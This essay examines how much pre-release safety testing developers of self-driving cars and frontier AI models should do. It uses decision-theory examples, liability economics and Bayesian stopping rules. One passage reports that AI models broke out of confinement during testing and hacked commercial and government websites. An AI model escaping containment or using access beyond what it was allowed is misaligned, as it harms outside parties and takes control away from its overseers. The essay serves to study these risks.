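# How much to test for safety before release under competitive and regulatory pressure

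## What the choice is and who makes it

Pre-release safety testing means trying out a product before the public can use it, to learn how often and in what circumstances it does harm. Makers of aircraft, drugs and cars have done it for decades. Developers of self-driving cars now do it too, as do developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. For both, the failures that matter most are rare, so a short round of tests can easily miss them, but a long one costs money and lets rivals get ahead. In some industries the developer decides how much testing is enough, while in others a regulator has to approve the product before it goes on sale.

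OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced the decision in May 2024, when its new model, GPT-4o, was almost ready. It scheduled the launch for May 13, the day before Google was due to present competing features at a conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites an unnamed source who said that safety staff got nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The same source said that safety teams pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati had sometimes delayed launches at their request, but this time she told them that the date was fixed. OpenAI disputes the story and says that only its internal safety processes determine when it releases a model.

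### Three questions in one argument

People who argue about a launch like this tend to conflate three questions: how much to test (which dangers to check for, and how many trials to run on each), how fast to test, and whether to release. Nine days is a poor measure of the amount of testing, since a large team with automated tests can do more in that time than a small team can in three months. A company can also decide whether to release before it has the test results. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o was neither complete nor fully verified at the launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe.

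These questions should be kept apart because they have different remedies. A safety team that asks for more time may want extra tests, the same tests at a more manageable pace, or a few weeks to fix problems the tests have already found. Hiring more staff helps with the pace, but it doesn't help when a company has promised a launch date and will keep it whatever the tests find. A company can also test a product, dislike the results and hold it back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

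Formal work usually has to merge some of these questions to keep the mathematics manageable. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017), a manufacturer chooses each quarter how many fixed-length tests to run next, so a single recurring choice sets both the amount and speed of testing. Release depends on meeting a standard that regulators may set.

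### Aggressive and conservative testing

Aggressive testing means running many tests soon and accepting the cost, delay and incidents that come with them. Conservative testing means running few tests at a time, or none. Both terms describe only testing, unlike in ordinary business talk, where an aggressive company hurries to market and a conservative one waits until it is sure. A company that tests conservatively may well be the reckless one if it runs three tests and then sells the product to everyone.

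Whether aggressive testing is dangerous depends mostly on who can get hurt during a test. Morton and colleagues write mainly about field tests, which take place in the real world, where a failure can injure someone. A self-driving car tested on a public road already does on a small scale what the finished product would do on a large one, so each extra mile of testing adds some chance of a crash. They call such a crash a hazardous event, a term that covers any harmful or warning outcome a tester can count, including disengagements, where the automated system hands over control or a human takes over.

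The best-known example of what can go wrong is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. An Uber test car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* states that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the car not to brake in an emergency and relied on the human operator to do so, but the operator was looking at her phone. There had been earlier warnings. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode over about a year and a half, most of them minor.

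More testing run that way would have put more strangers at risk. Testing less would not necessarily have been safer, because if Uber had kept its cars off the road and later sold them with the same fault, many more pedestrians would have been exposed to it. Better supervision of the operators would probably have done more good than any change in the number of test miles.

Laboratory testing is usually the reverse case. When researchers put ten thousand dangerous requests to an AI model on a closed system, the bad answers stay in a log file. Another thousand requests takes computing power and staff time but harms nobody, so testing aggressively is normally the careful choice. There are exceptions, including a serious one in 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken out of their confinement during testing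 and training and hacked into commercial and government websites. If confinement fails, a laboratory test of a model that can act on the internet can harm outsiders, just as a field test can.

### What a test costs and what it brings

The most obvious cost of testing is the money spent on test vehicles, staff and computing. Morton and colleagues leave this cost out of their calculations but suggest that manufacturers may want to include it.

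Delay probably weighs more for AI companies. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of how well tests track dangerous abilities in AI systems, assumes that a developer with competitors loses a great deal by waiting. It concludes that companies therefore have a strong incentive to keep the testing period short and predictable. The sums involved have grown since. Goldman Sachs estimates that spending on AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years, as cited in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), and the leading companies have to stay ahead to earn that money back. Delay can also hurt the public. If a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, people die during each extra month of testing in crashes that the car would have avoided.

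The third drawback is the risk of incidents, the worst of which are fatal, as in the Tempe crash. Less serious incidents also matter, because a crash during a field test both causes harm and counts as evidence against the product.

A final, less obvious drawback of testing is that it can reveal something the developer would rather not know. A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after GPT-4o launched, a safety researcher at OpenAI found that the model seemed to exceed the company's own limit for persuasion, its ability to talk people into beliefs or actions. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium" and had promised not to release any model rated "high". The company replied that the later, higher scores came from a flaw in the test method, and it may be right. Still, an unwelcome result forces a developer to fix the product, withdraw it or explain the result away, and it leaves a record that others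 may find.

Testing has three benefits to weigh against these drawbacks. It finds faults that engineers can then repair. It also provides evidence for people outside the company, such as regulators, customers and insurers, who have no other good reason to believe that the product is safe. Finally, a test can improve the release decision, but only if some possible result would change the developer's decision. If the launch date is fixed to beat a rival by one day, most of that last benefit disappears, though the tests may still find faults to repair afterwards.

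The harm from skipping tests tends to come later and to fall on other people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Rivalry and time pressure led Boeing to introduce an automatic system for stabilising the aircraft. Inadequate testing and pilot training then led to two crashes within months of each other, which killed 346 people.

### Outside approval and self-approval

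Under outside approval, a developer may not release its product until an independent party agrees. For some high-risk consumer products, that party is a "notified body", an accredited organisation that, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), must review the design, carry out tests and issue reports supporting the manufacturer's declaration. Governments sometimes step in earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds that public authorities oversee several kinds of work with biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides before these products reach the market. Where a permit is needed, its terms limit what the holder may do.

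Under self-approval, the developer decides on its own judgement that the product is ready, though it may still have to meet legal standards. In the United States, for example, federal law sets safety standards for cars and requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles meet them (NHTSA, 2020). NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, tests vehicles for compliance but does not approve them. Many other countries follow a United Nations system called type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold. The American Automotive Policy Council, an industry group, calls the UN system "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but verify". It prefers the American system, arguing that the threat of random checks gives manufacturers a reason to exceed the standards by a margin.

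Self-driving cars in the United States fall between the two arrangements. Federal standards rely on self-certification, but a state can require a permit before a company tests automated vehicles on its roads. Arizona asked for very little in 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum, state officials told crash investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies. The NTSB later urged Arizona to require a detailed application from every developer and have a group of experts evaluate it before granting a permit. This would require outside approval for testing, but not for the product itself.

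Frontier AI models in the United States fall almost entirely under self-approval. A June 2026 presidential order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and states that it authorises no mandatory licence. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach in nearly the same phrase that the car makers use: companies design their own risk management, and public bodies get the means to check their claims.

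In the United States at the end of 2026, frontier AI companies decide for themselves when a product is safe enough, although Morton and colleagues assumed in 2017 that policymakers, not manufacturers, would probably make that decision for safety-critical products. A manufacturer that needs approval tests to convince someone else and plans its tests around that person's standard, whereas an AI company writes the standard, picks the tests, interprets the scores and then rules on its own product. OpenAI did all of this in the dispute about GPT-4o's persuasion score. Outside approval does not guarantee safety either, since the US aviation regulator had certified the 737 MAX.

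### Beliefs, patience and other people's losses

Every developer begins testing with some knowledge of the risk from earlier products, simulations and its engineers' judgement. A starting belief, which statisticians call a Bayesian prior, expresses this knowledge as a probability for each possible level of risk before the next test. Updating means revising those probabilities after the test, in proportion to how likely each level of risk made the result.

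In a made-up case, a developer thinks it 80 percent likely that its AI agent does something seriously unsafe once in 1,000 tasks, and 20 percent likely that it does so once in 100. It runs 200 test tasks. If nothing bad happens, the probability of the lower rate rises from 80 to about 96 percent. If the agent acts unsafely once, the probability falls from 80 to about 71 percent, and if it does so twice, to about 19 percent. Clean results change the developer's view only a little because it expected them, while two unsafe actions make it think the higher rate more likely. A developer that started at 50 percent would need more clean tasks to become equally confident, so people who agree on every test result can still disagree about release.

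The discount factor represents a company's patience as a number from 0 to 1, the value of a reward next period relative to the same reward now. If a release this quarter would be worth 100, the same release three quarters later is worth about 73 today with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, and 12.5 with a factor of 0.5. A company that expects a rival to launch next month behaves much like one with a low discount factor, even if its managers are patient.

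These numbers cover only what the developer itself stands to gain or lose. They leave out external harm, which falls on others and which the developer does not pay for. Suppose an undetected fault would do $10 million of damage, of which the company expects to pay $2 million, and a $3 million test is certain to reveal the fault in time for a repair. If the fault is certainly there, the test is worth the money for everyone taken together but not for the company. Market pressure can give companies a reason to prevent some of this harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, point out that firms often make products safer without any threat of a lawsuit, since sales may fall when products harm consumers. That argument is weaker for the pedestrian in Tempe, who was not Uber's customer, or for the owner of a website that somebody else's AI agent breaks into.

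Governments have two main ways of making developers take such harm into account. Rules before release set a standard that developers must meet or face a penalty, even if no one has been harmed. Liability applies after harm occurs. Segerson's *Liability versus Regulation for Controlling Product-Related Risks* defines it as the victim of an accident suing the responsible party for money. Liability can still affect testing before release, because a company that expects to pay for a crash has a reason to look for its cause beforehand. Mills reports that President Trump is among those who see a safe future for AI and point to possible civil or criminal liability for companies that fail to make their products safe.

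In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the regulator knows too little about the risk to set exactly the right standard, and liability is weakened because some victims never sue and some injurers cannot pay in full. Either method can work better than the other in this model, but using both is generally best. Inability to pay matters most in the largest accidents. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the prospect of being sued for damages beyond that amount gives it no further reason to test.

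## When a safety test is worth its cost

A test costs money and time whatever it finds. To judge whether it is worth that, developers have to compare what they would do with the result to what they would do without it. The small model below illustrates this comparison with invented numbers. It treats a product as either harmful or harmless, but real products cause hazardous events at some rate, so a more realistic model would use a probability distribution over possible rates.

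### One product, one test

A developer earns 100 from selling a product. If the product is harmful, the developer also pays for the 150 of damage it causes, for a net loss of 50. A test always shows correctly whether the product is harmful. It costs 5, including the cost of delay, which rivals can increase. Before testing, the developer believes the product is harmful with probability q.

Selling the product untested earns 100 − 150q on average, and dropping it untested earns nothing. If the developer tests the product and sells it only if it passes, the developer earns 100(1 − q) − 5 on average, because a harmless product brings in 100 and the test costs 5 either way.

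| Belief that the product is harmful (q) | Sell untested | Test, then decide | Drop untested | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.5 | 90 | 0 | Sell untested |
| 30% | 55 | 65 | 0 | Test |
| 80% | −20 | 15 | 0 | Test |
| 97% | −45.5 | −2 | 0 | Drop untested |

The test avoids a loss of 50 with probability q, so it is better than selling untested when 50q is more than 5, or q is above 10%. With probability 1 − q, it shows that the product can be sold for a gain of 100, so it is better than dropping the product when 100(1 − q) is more than 5, or q is below 95%. Testing is therefore the best choice only when q is between 10% and 95%. For a test that costs d, the range is d/50 to 1 − d/100.

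The test's value, before subtracting its cost, is the expected gain from being able to change the release decision after seeing the result. Without a test, the developer would sell the product if q is below two thirds, and the test is then worth 50q. Above two thirds, the developer would drop the product, and the test is worth 100(1 − q). The value peaks at about 33 when q is two thirds, where the developer is indifferent between selling and dropping, so a test that costs more than that is not worth running whatever the value of q.

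If the product goes to twice as many people, the earnings and the damage both double but a laboratory test costs the same, so the range widens to between 5% and 97.5%. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* accounts for scale by estimating failures in the field from the number of units deployed and how much people will use them.

The upper limit is less robust than the lower one because it depends on the test having a fixed cost. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models an AI developer that can test its product on as small a sample of users as it likes. The best sample size shrinks as the outlook worsens but never reaches zero, so the upper limit disappears. The lower limit remains because a developer that expects little harm still skips the trial and releases to everyone at once.

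### Only a result that could change the decision has value

Beyond each limit, the test is so unlikely to change the decision that it is not worth its price. If no result would change the decision, the test is not worth running even if it is free.

The classic source is Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Howard asks what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either number. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing its own cost, although the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. The company can do more with the rival bid, because knowing it lets the company bid just under the rival and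 win, or stay out.

Two more of Howard's lessons apply to safety testing. First, a real experiment is never worth paying more for than a clairvoyant, since no experiment can do better than certainty. Second, pieces of information can be worth more together than separately. In the bidding example, knowing the cost is worth 1/96 by itself but adds 2/96 once the company also knows the rival bid. A developer that values each test separately can therefore turn down one that would be worth running alongside another.

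Doctors have used the same reasoning since 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out two limits on the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the "test threshold" the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment threshold" the doctor should treat without testing. The limits depend heavily on the stakes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) estimates them for South African hospital patients with HIV and suspected tuberculosis. For stable patients, a rapid test was worth using when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, for whom waiting is dangerous, the range was 0.08% to 23%.

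### Tests that miss faults

Real tests make mistakes, so suppose the test misses half of all harmful products but passes every harmless one. It avoids the loss of 50 only half as often, so the lower limit doubles to 20%. The upper limit falls because some of the products that pass are harmful. Selling whatever passes brings 100(1 − q) − 25q − 5 on average, which is positive only when q is below 76%. Above 80%, the test would be worthless even if it were free, because a product that passed would still have more than a two-thirds chance of being harmful, and the developer would drop it anyway.

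False alarms narrow the range further. If the same test also fails one harmless product in ten, it is worth running only between about 43% and 74%. So a weak test can be not worth running even when a good one certainly would be, and knowing that a product was tested is of little use without knowing how often the test misses harmful products.

A cheap test with a known weakness can still be worth running first. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, discuss how much testing European Union regulators may reasonably demand of AI developers. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to costlier ones if the first results are inconclusive or worrying. One of their examples is HonestCyberEval, which shows an AI model the section of code that contains a security flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw. A model that fails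 even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger. More realistic and expensive tests can then settle the doubtful cases.

Suppose, in the illustration, that a screening test costs 1, clears 60% of harmless products and never clears a harmful one. The developer runs the perfect test only on products that the screen doesn't clear. At q = 10%, the expected cost of testing falls from 5 to 3.3, and the lower limit for testing drops from 10% to about 6%. Such exact figures are rarely available for real evaluations. Mougan and colleagues say that weighing an evaluation's information against its burden is still an open problem.

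### When the developer pays for only part of the harm

So far the developer has paid for all the damage. Suppose instead that it pays only 90 of the 150, and outsiders bear the other 60. A harmful product then earns the developer 100 − 90 = 10, so it would sell even after a bad result. By the rule above, the test has no private value whatever the developer believes beforehand, so the developer has no reason to run it even if it is free.

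For society, which counts gains and losses whoever bears them, the test is still worth its cost of 5 whenever q is between 10% and 95%, assuming that the developer's 100 reflects a real benefit of the same size. At q = 50%, an untested sale brings the developer 55 on average but society only 25, while testing the product and dropping it if it proves harmful would bring society 45. Merely ordering this developer to run the test would make things slightly worse, because the developer would spend the 5 and sell the product whatever the result.

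The test stops being worth its price to the developer well before the developer's share of the harm reaches zero. If the developer pays 120 of the 150, testing becomes worthwhile at 25% instead of 10%. If it pays less than about 105, testing is never worthwhile for the developer.

This sudden stop comes partly from having a single all-or-nothing test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead lets companies choose any level of effort in verifying their AI systems, and effort declines gradually as the share of the harm they bear falls. The paper also points out that companies have less reason to verify because others can use the resulting tools, precedents and knowledge without paying for them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar problem between an AI provider and the businesses that build on its model. The provider may spend too little on safety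 because its fees capture only part of the value of that spending to its customers. Tsoy's analysis concerns safety training and everyday errors such as bad advice, so it supports the general point about incentives more than any claim about tests for catastrophic risks.

It is hard to say what share of the harm from their systems AI developers bear, and the share surely varies by type of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on third parties. Its example is AI-generated intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm.

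Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes closes the gap in the model. In the economics of accidents, Shavell, and Kaplow and Shavell, likewise showed in 1992 that strict liability, under which injurers pay for all the harm they cause however careful they were, gives them the socially right incentive to learn about their risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, find that insurance can undo this incentive. A company that stays ignorant can insure at the price for an average risk, whereas one that investigates may learn that it belongs to a group that costs more to insure. Rules that make liability depend on what the developer knew can also distort the incentive.

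### Tests that guide repairs

For many products, the main point of testing is to find faults and fix them, but the model so far leaves out repairs. Suppose the developer again bears the full 150, the test shows where the fault is, and fixing it costs 30. A harmful product is then worth 70 after repair. The perfect test is now worth its cost at any q above about 4%, and there is no longer an upper limit, because even a product that is certain to be harmful is worth testing in order to repair it.

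The option to repair gives even the developer that pays only 90 a reason to test again. It would rather spend 30 on a fix than 90 on damages, so it tests whenever q is above about 8%. Society would want it to start at 4%, so a much smaller gap remains. The rule about changing decisions still holds as long as "repair" counts as one of the decisions. But the objection does show that private incentives to test are strongest for faults that are cheap to fix and weakest where the only remedy is to give up the product.

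In 1988, S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows asked how long a company should test a program for bugs before releasing it. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains their answer with a simulated program containing 1,250 bugs. Each day of testing finds about 2% of the remaining bugs, and fixing a bug before release rather than after saves a fifth of the cost of a testing day. Under their rule, testing stops on day 82, with 989 bugs found and about 261 left. Another day would find roughly five more, saving about as much as the day costs. If each early fix saved the full cost of a testing day, the same rule would leave only about 52 bugs.

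Chavez (2000), in *A decision-analytic stopping rule for validation of commercial software systems*, argued that software is ready for release when it strikes a reasonable balance between engineering and commercial aims, and that it doesn't have to reach an objective degree of correctness first. The method starts from the engineers' estimate of the program's quality, revises it as bugs turn up, and compares the cost of dissatisfied customers with the cost of a declining market position.

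That balance suits ordinary software better than cars or AI agents. Morton and colleagues point out that leftover bugs in commercial software may annoy customers but will not kill them.

### Developers that misjudge the risk

A harder objection is that q is only the developer's opinion, and developers tend to think well of their own products. If the well-informed figure is 30% but the developer believes 5%, it sells the product without testing it and gives up 10 on average. Its confidence also keeps it from running the test that could have corrected its estimate.

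Making developers pay in full for the harm they cause doesn't solve this. Guerreiro and colleagues show that it leads to the right decisions only if developers and society hold the same beliefs, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Competition may also favour optimists. In another paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, Capen, Clapp and Campbell found that the winner of an auction for oil rights tends to be the company that most overestimates the oil. By analogy, the first company to release a risky product may well be the one that most underestimates the danger.

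An error in q, the developer's estimate of the risk, matters only if it moves the estimate across one of the limits. A developer that puts the risk at 15% when it is really 60% is badly wrong but still runs the test. Overconfidence is also less likely to make a developer skip a low-cost test, since a perfect test that costs 0.5 is worth running for anyone who puts the risk above 1%.

People can also make errors when they combine probabilities into a decision. In studies reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors would not treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while the calculated threshold was around 2% to 3%. The doctors' estimates of the separate harms were close to those in the medical literature, and the gap seemed to arise when they weighed the harms together. AI models show a related weakness. In Tafveez (2026), *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence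 Before Acting?*, models chose whether to inspect safety evidence before a deployment decision. They responded strongly to how severe the problem would be and to the cost of looking. But raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they looked by at most 21 percentage points. In the illustration above, the same increase makes a perfect test six times as valuable.

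Writing the calculation down guards against this kind of mistake. It also shows outsiders what a developer's decision assumes, so they can ask for the evidence. For example, a developer that bears all the harm and sells its product after turning down a perfect test costing 5 is acting as if the chance that the product is harmful were below 10%.

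## Setting the safety bar and stating a starting belief

Even a very good self-driving car will occasionally be in a fatal crash, so "safe enough" has to mean a rate of hazardous events that people are willing to accept. Nobody can observe a product's true rate directly. A developer sees only how many events occurred over some distance or number of tasks, and an unsafe product can have few events by chance.

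A safety bar therefore needs two numbers: the highest acceptable rate, and how sure the developer must be that the true rate is no higher. Morton and colleagues write this as

P(λ ≤ λ_ref) ≥ C_ref

where λ is the expected number of hazardous events over one test of a fixed length, λ_ref is the highest acceptable value and C_ref is the required confidence. They suggest human drivers' rates as a provisional λ_ref for self-driving cars, and expect C_ref to be a standard level such as 95% or 99%. It is convenient to make each test just long enough that a product exactly at the bar would have one event on average. The bar is then λ_ref = 1, and one test covers one "reference distance".

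### From a count of events to a belief

If events occur independently at a constant rate, the number in one test follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k events) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

A product exactly at the bar has a 37% chance of completing one test with no events (a "clean" test) and a 5% chance of completing three clean tests in a row.

The developer's belief about λ also needs a mathematical form. Morton and colleagues use a Gamma distribution, whose density is

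p(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean of this belief is α/β and its variance is α/β². Roughly speaking, α counts the events the developer has seen or imagines having seen, and β counts the tests. This makes updating very simple. After k events in n tests, α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n.

A Gamma belief can't be perfectly flat, but it comes close with α = 1 and β just above 0. After n reference distances without an event, the probability that the product meets the bar is then 1 − e^(−n). So a developer that starts with almost no opinion needs about three event-free distances to reach 95% and 4.6 to reach 99%. To reach 95% with one event, it needs 4.7 distances in total, and with two events it needs 6.3.

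The same rule works for AI agents if its assumptions hold. If the bar is one seriously unsafe action in 10,000 tasks, the developer needs about 30,000 test tasks without one.

These figures assume that the product doesn't change during testing, that the tests cover the conditions of real use in the right proportions, and that failures are independent. Morton and colleagues warn that testing some situations more than others can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, a million miles on quiet suburban roads is weak evidence of safety in a city centre at night. Failures may also not be independent, since one software fault may cause several crashes in the same week. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore adds a separate unknown probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If failures come in clusters, long stretches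 without failure are common even in a bad product, so a clean record is weaker evidence than the Poisson model implies.

### Fatal crashes and 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. It uses the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the bar. One reference distance is then about 92 million miles, and three are about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles.

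RAND used classical statistics, in which "95% confidence" means that if the car were worse than the bar, there would be at most a 5% chance of a clean run this long. This isn't the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what one believed beforehand. With a nearly flat starting belief, the two approaches happen to give almost the same number of miles.

Safety is much harder to demonstrate for a car that is only slightly better than human drivers. If its death rate is 80% of the human rate, it has only about a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles of driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate that such a car would cause about 43 deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone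 cannot provide enough evidence, at least for deaths and injuries.

That conclusion has held up fairly well. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Even with no deaths over that distance, a developer who started with a nearly flat belief would be only 84% confident that the cars meet the human standard. Waymo covered most of those miles after opening its service to the public, too late to inform the original decision to release.

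### Two developers with different starting beliefs

A better-informed starting belief can greatly change the amount of testing required. Morton and colleagues turn outside evidence into a Gamma belief by choosing a mean μ, the event rate the evidence suggests, and a variance σ², which is small if the evidence is a reliable guide to the product. The Gamma parameters are then β = μ/σ² and α = μβ.

Suppose the bar is 1 and the required confidence is 95%. One developer has evidence suggesting a rate of 0.5, with variance 0.1. This gives β = 5 and α = 2.5, so the developer is already 92.5% confident that the rate is below the bar before testing. One clean test raises this to 96.5%, and the product passes. If an event occurs in that test, confidence falls to about 90%, and the developer needs just over one more clean test.

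Another developer has equally precise evidence, but it points to a rate of 1, exactly at the bar. Its starting belief has α = β = 10, which gives a starting confidence of only 54%. This developer needs 5.7 clean tests, almost twice as many as a developer with no opinion. Based on its own belief, the chance of a clean run that long is about 1%, compared with the previous developer's 63% chance of passing its single test.

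A developer who knows more can have to test more than one with no opinion. Ten events in ten tests is a mediocre record, and the first developer needs more than a few clean tests to outweigh it, while the second starts with no such record.

### When outside evidence raises the burden

To study this effect, Morton and colleagues took every combination of 1 to 50 events and 1 to 50 tests and counted how many of these records would be good enough to stop testing, with and without outside evidence. The results fell into three patterns, depending on how far below the bar the evidence puts the rate. The table illustrates them with the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence.

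| Mean of starting belief | Variance | Confidence before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat belief | – | About 0% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 92.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 97% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 66% | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 84% | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 96% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 54% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 51% | 17.0 |

Evidence that puts the mean well below the bar, for example at 0.5, reduces the testing burden. The reduction is largest when the variance is small and shrinks as the variance grows.

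When the mean is 0.9, just below the bar of 1, the effect depends on how precise the evidence is. Very precise evidence removes the need for tests because it leaves little chance that the true rate is above the bar. Moderately precise evidence increases the amount of testing needed, since the rate could easily be slightly above the bar and a few clean tests can't rule that out. Very imprecise evidence makes little difference in Morton and colleagues' count.

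When the evidence points to a rate at or above the bar, the burden increases regardless of the variance. More precise evidence increases it further, as the last two rows show.

Morton and colleagues draw two lessons for regulators. Good outside evidence can justify asking for fewer real-world tests, though how many fewer depends on how well it predicts the product's behaviour. If outside evidence suggests that a product may not be safe enough, the regulator should always ask for more tests. The second lesson seems more useful in practice, because developers have a strong incentive to bring up only favourable evidence.

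### Where a starting belief can come from

Morton and colleagues name three possible sources: simulation, similar products the developer has already tested, and more common kinds of event. Each requires judging how well evidence of one kind carries over to another.

Simulation is the cheapest source of test miles. Zhao and colleagues note that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation. A simulated mile should not count as a real one. If it did, 10 billion clean miles would be over 100 reference distances for deaths, which would settle the question of safety. But a simulator contains only the situations that its designers thought of or copied from the road, and the variance of the starting belief should reflect this doubt. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026)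 examines the related question of how faithful operational data need to be.

Earlier versions of a product are better evidence, but even slight doubt that a new version is as safe means it needs testing of its own. Zhao and colleagues imagine that version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to meet the human standard under their assumptions about A. The company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no road testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than A's because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting A but knows only that B is probably no worse. For products that change every few weeks, such as self-driving software or AI models, confidence that an update has done no harm may matter more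 than the old version's record.

In the same calculation, a longer clean record for A increases the testing that B needs past a certain point. This is because an extraordinarily good record suggests that A may be exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for B to be worse.

Common events yield evidence much faster than rare ones. Morton and colleagues estimate that human drivers travel 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes and about 100 million between fatal ones. Three times the distance between police-reported crashes is only 1.6 million miles, which a modest fleet can drive in a year. The weak point is inferring death rates from crash rates, because a car that has fewer minor collisions than a human driver may still have rare failures at high speed that a human would avoid. Zhao and colleagues also oppose basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, although they think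 forecasts from that trend are useful for planning.

Even common events are informative only if we know the distance driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that American companies must report automated-vehicle crashes but not the miles driven or whether a human driver was on board. Without the number of miles, n, we can't turn the number of crashes, k, into a crash rate.

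### How a developer can abuse it

A developer that chooses its own starting belief can choose how much it has to test. In the table, halving the variance from 0.1 to 0.05 at a mean of 0.5 removes the last test. Few outsiders could say which of the two variances is right. Morton and colleagues accept that the choice of starting belief can greatly affect the result, and say that anyone making serious use of their model must justify their choice.

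Stating great uncertainty through a Gamma belief can make the safety bar easier to pass. If the mean stays at 0.5 and the variance rises to 10, then α = 0.025 and β = 0.05, and the developer is 94% confident before testing and needs only about 3% of one clean test. This happens because a Gamma distribution with so large a variance puts most of its probability very close to zero and balances this with a small chance of enormous rates. A single event would remove the advantage, since the developer would then need about three tests in total. But with events as rare as fatal crashes, the developer could well pass before any event occurred.

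This example supports a more general objection by Zhao and colleagues. Someone who has to state a complete probability distribution will usually pick a mathematically convenient one, whose shape adds assumptions that nobody has justified. These assumptions do little harm when there is plenty of data, but they can decide the result when there are few or no events.

Giving up starting beliefs would stop developers from manipulating them, but it would also discard real knowledge, and developers would need 275 million miles of testing to meet the bar on deaths. It seems better to keep starting beliefs and make them hard to manipulate. The developer should at least state its belief and the reasons for it before testing starts, and show how the answer changes under a less favourable belief.

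### Stricter rules for stopping

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and was supposed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. With a uniform starting belief, 99% confidence that it met this target required 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If a failure occurred, the engineers would have to find and repair the fault, then decide how long the next test should be.

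Littlewood and Wright show that treating repaired software as new and repeating the same test can be too lenient. This approach gives no credit for the demands that the software handled correctly before it failed, but it also ignores the failure, and an early failure is evidence of lower quality. Under their calculation, the next test must run for 5,635 demands without a failure if the software failed on the 1,000th demand, and 6,634 if it failed on the first. Even software that nobody had repaired would eventually pass if the same test were repeated enough times.

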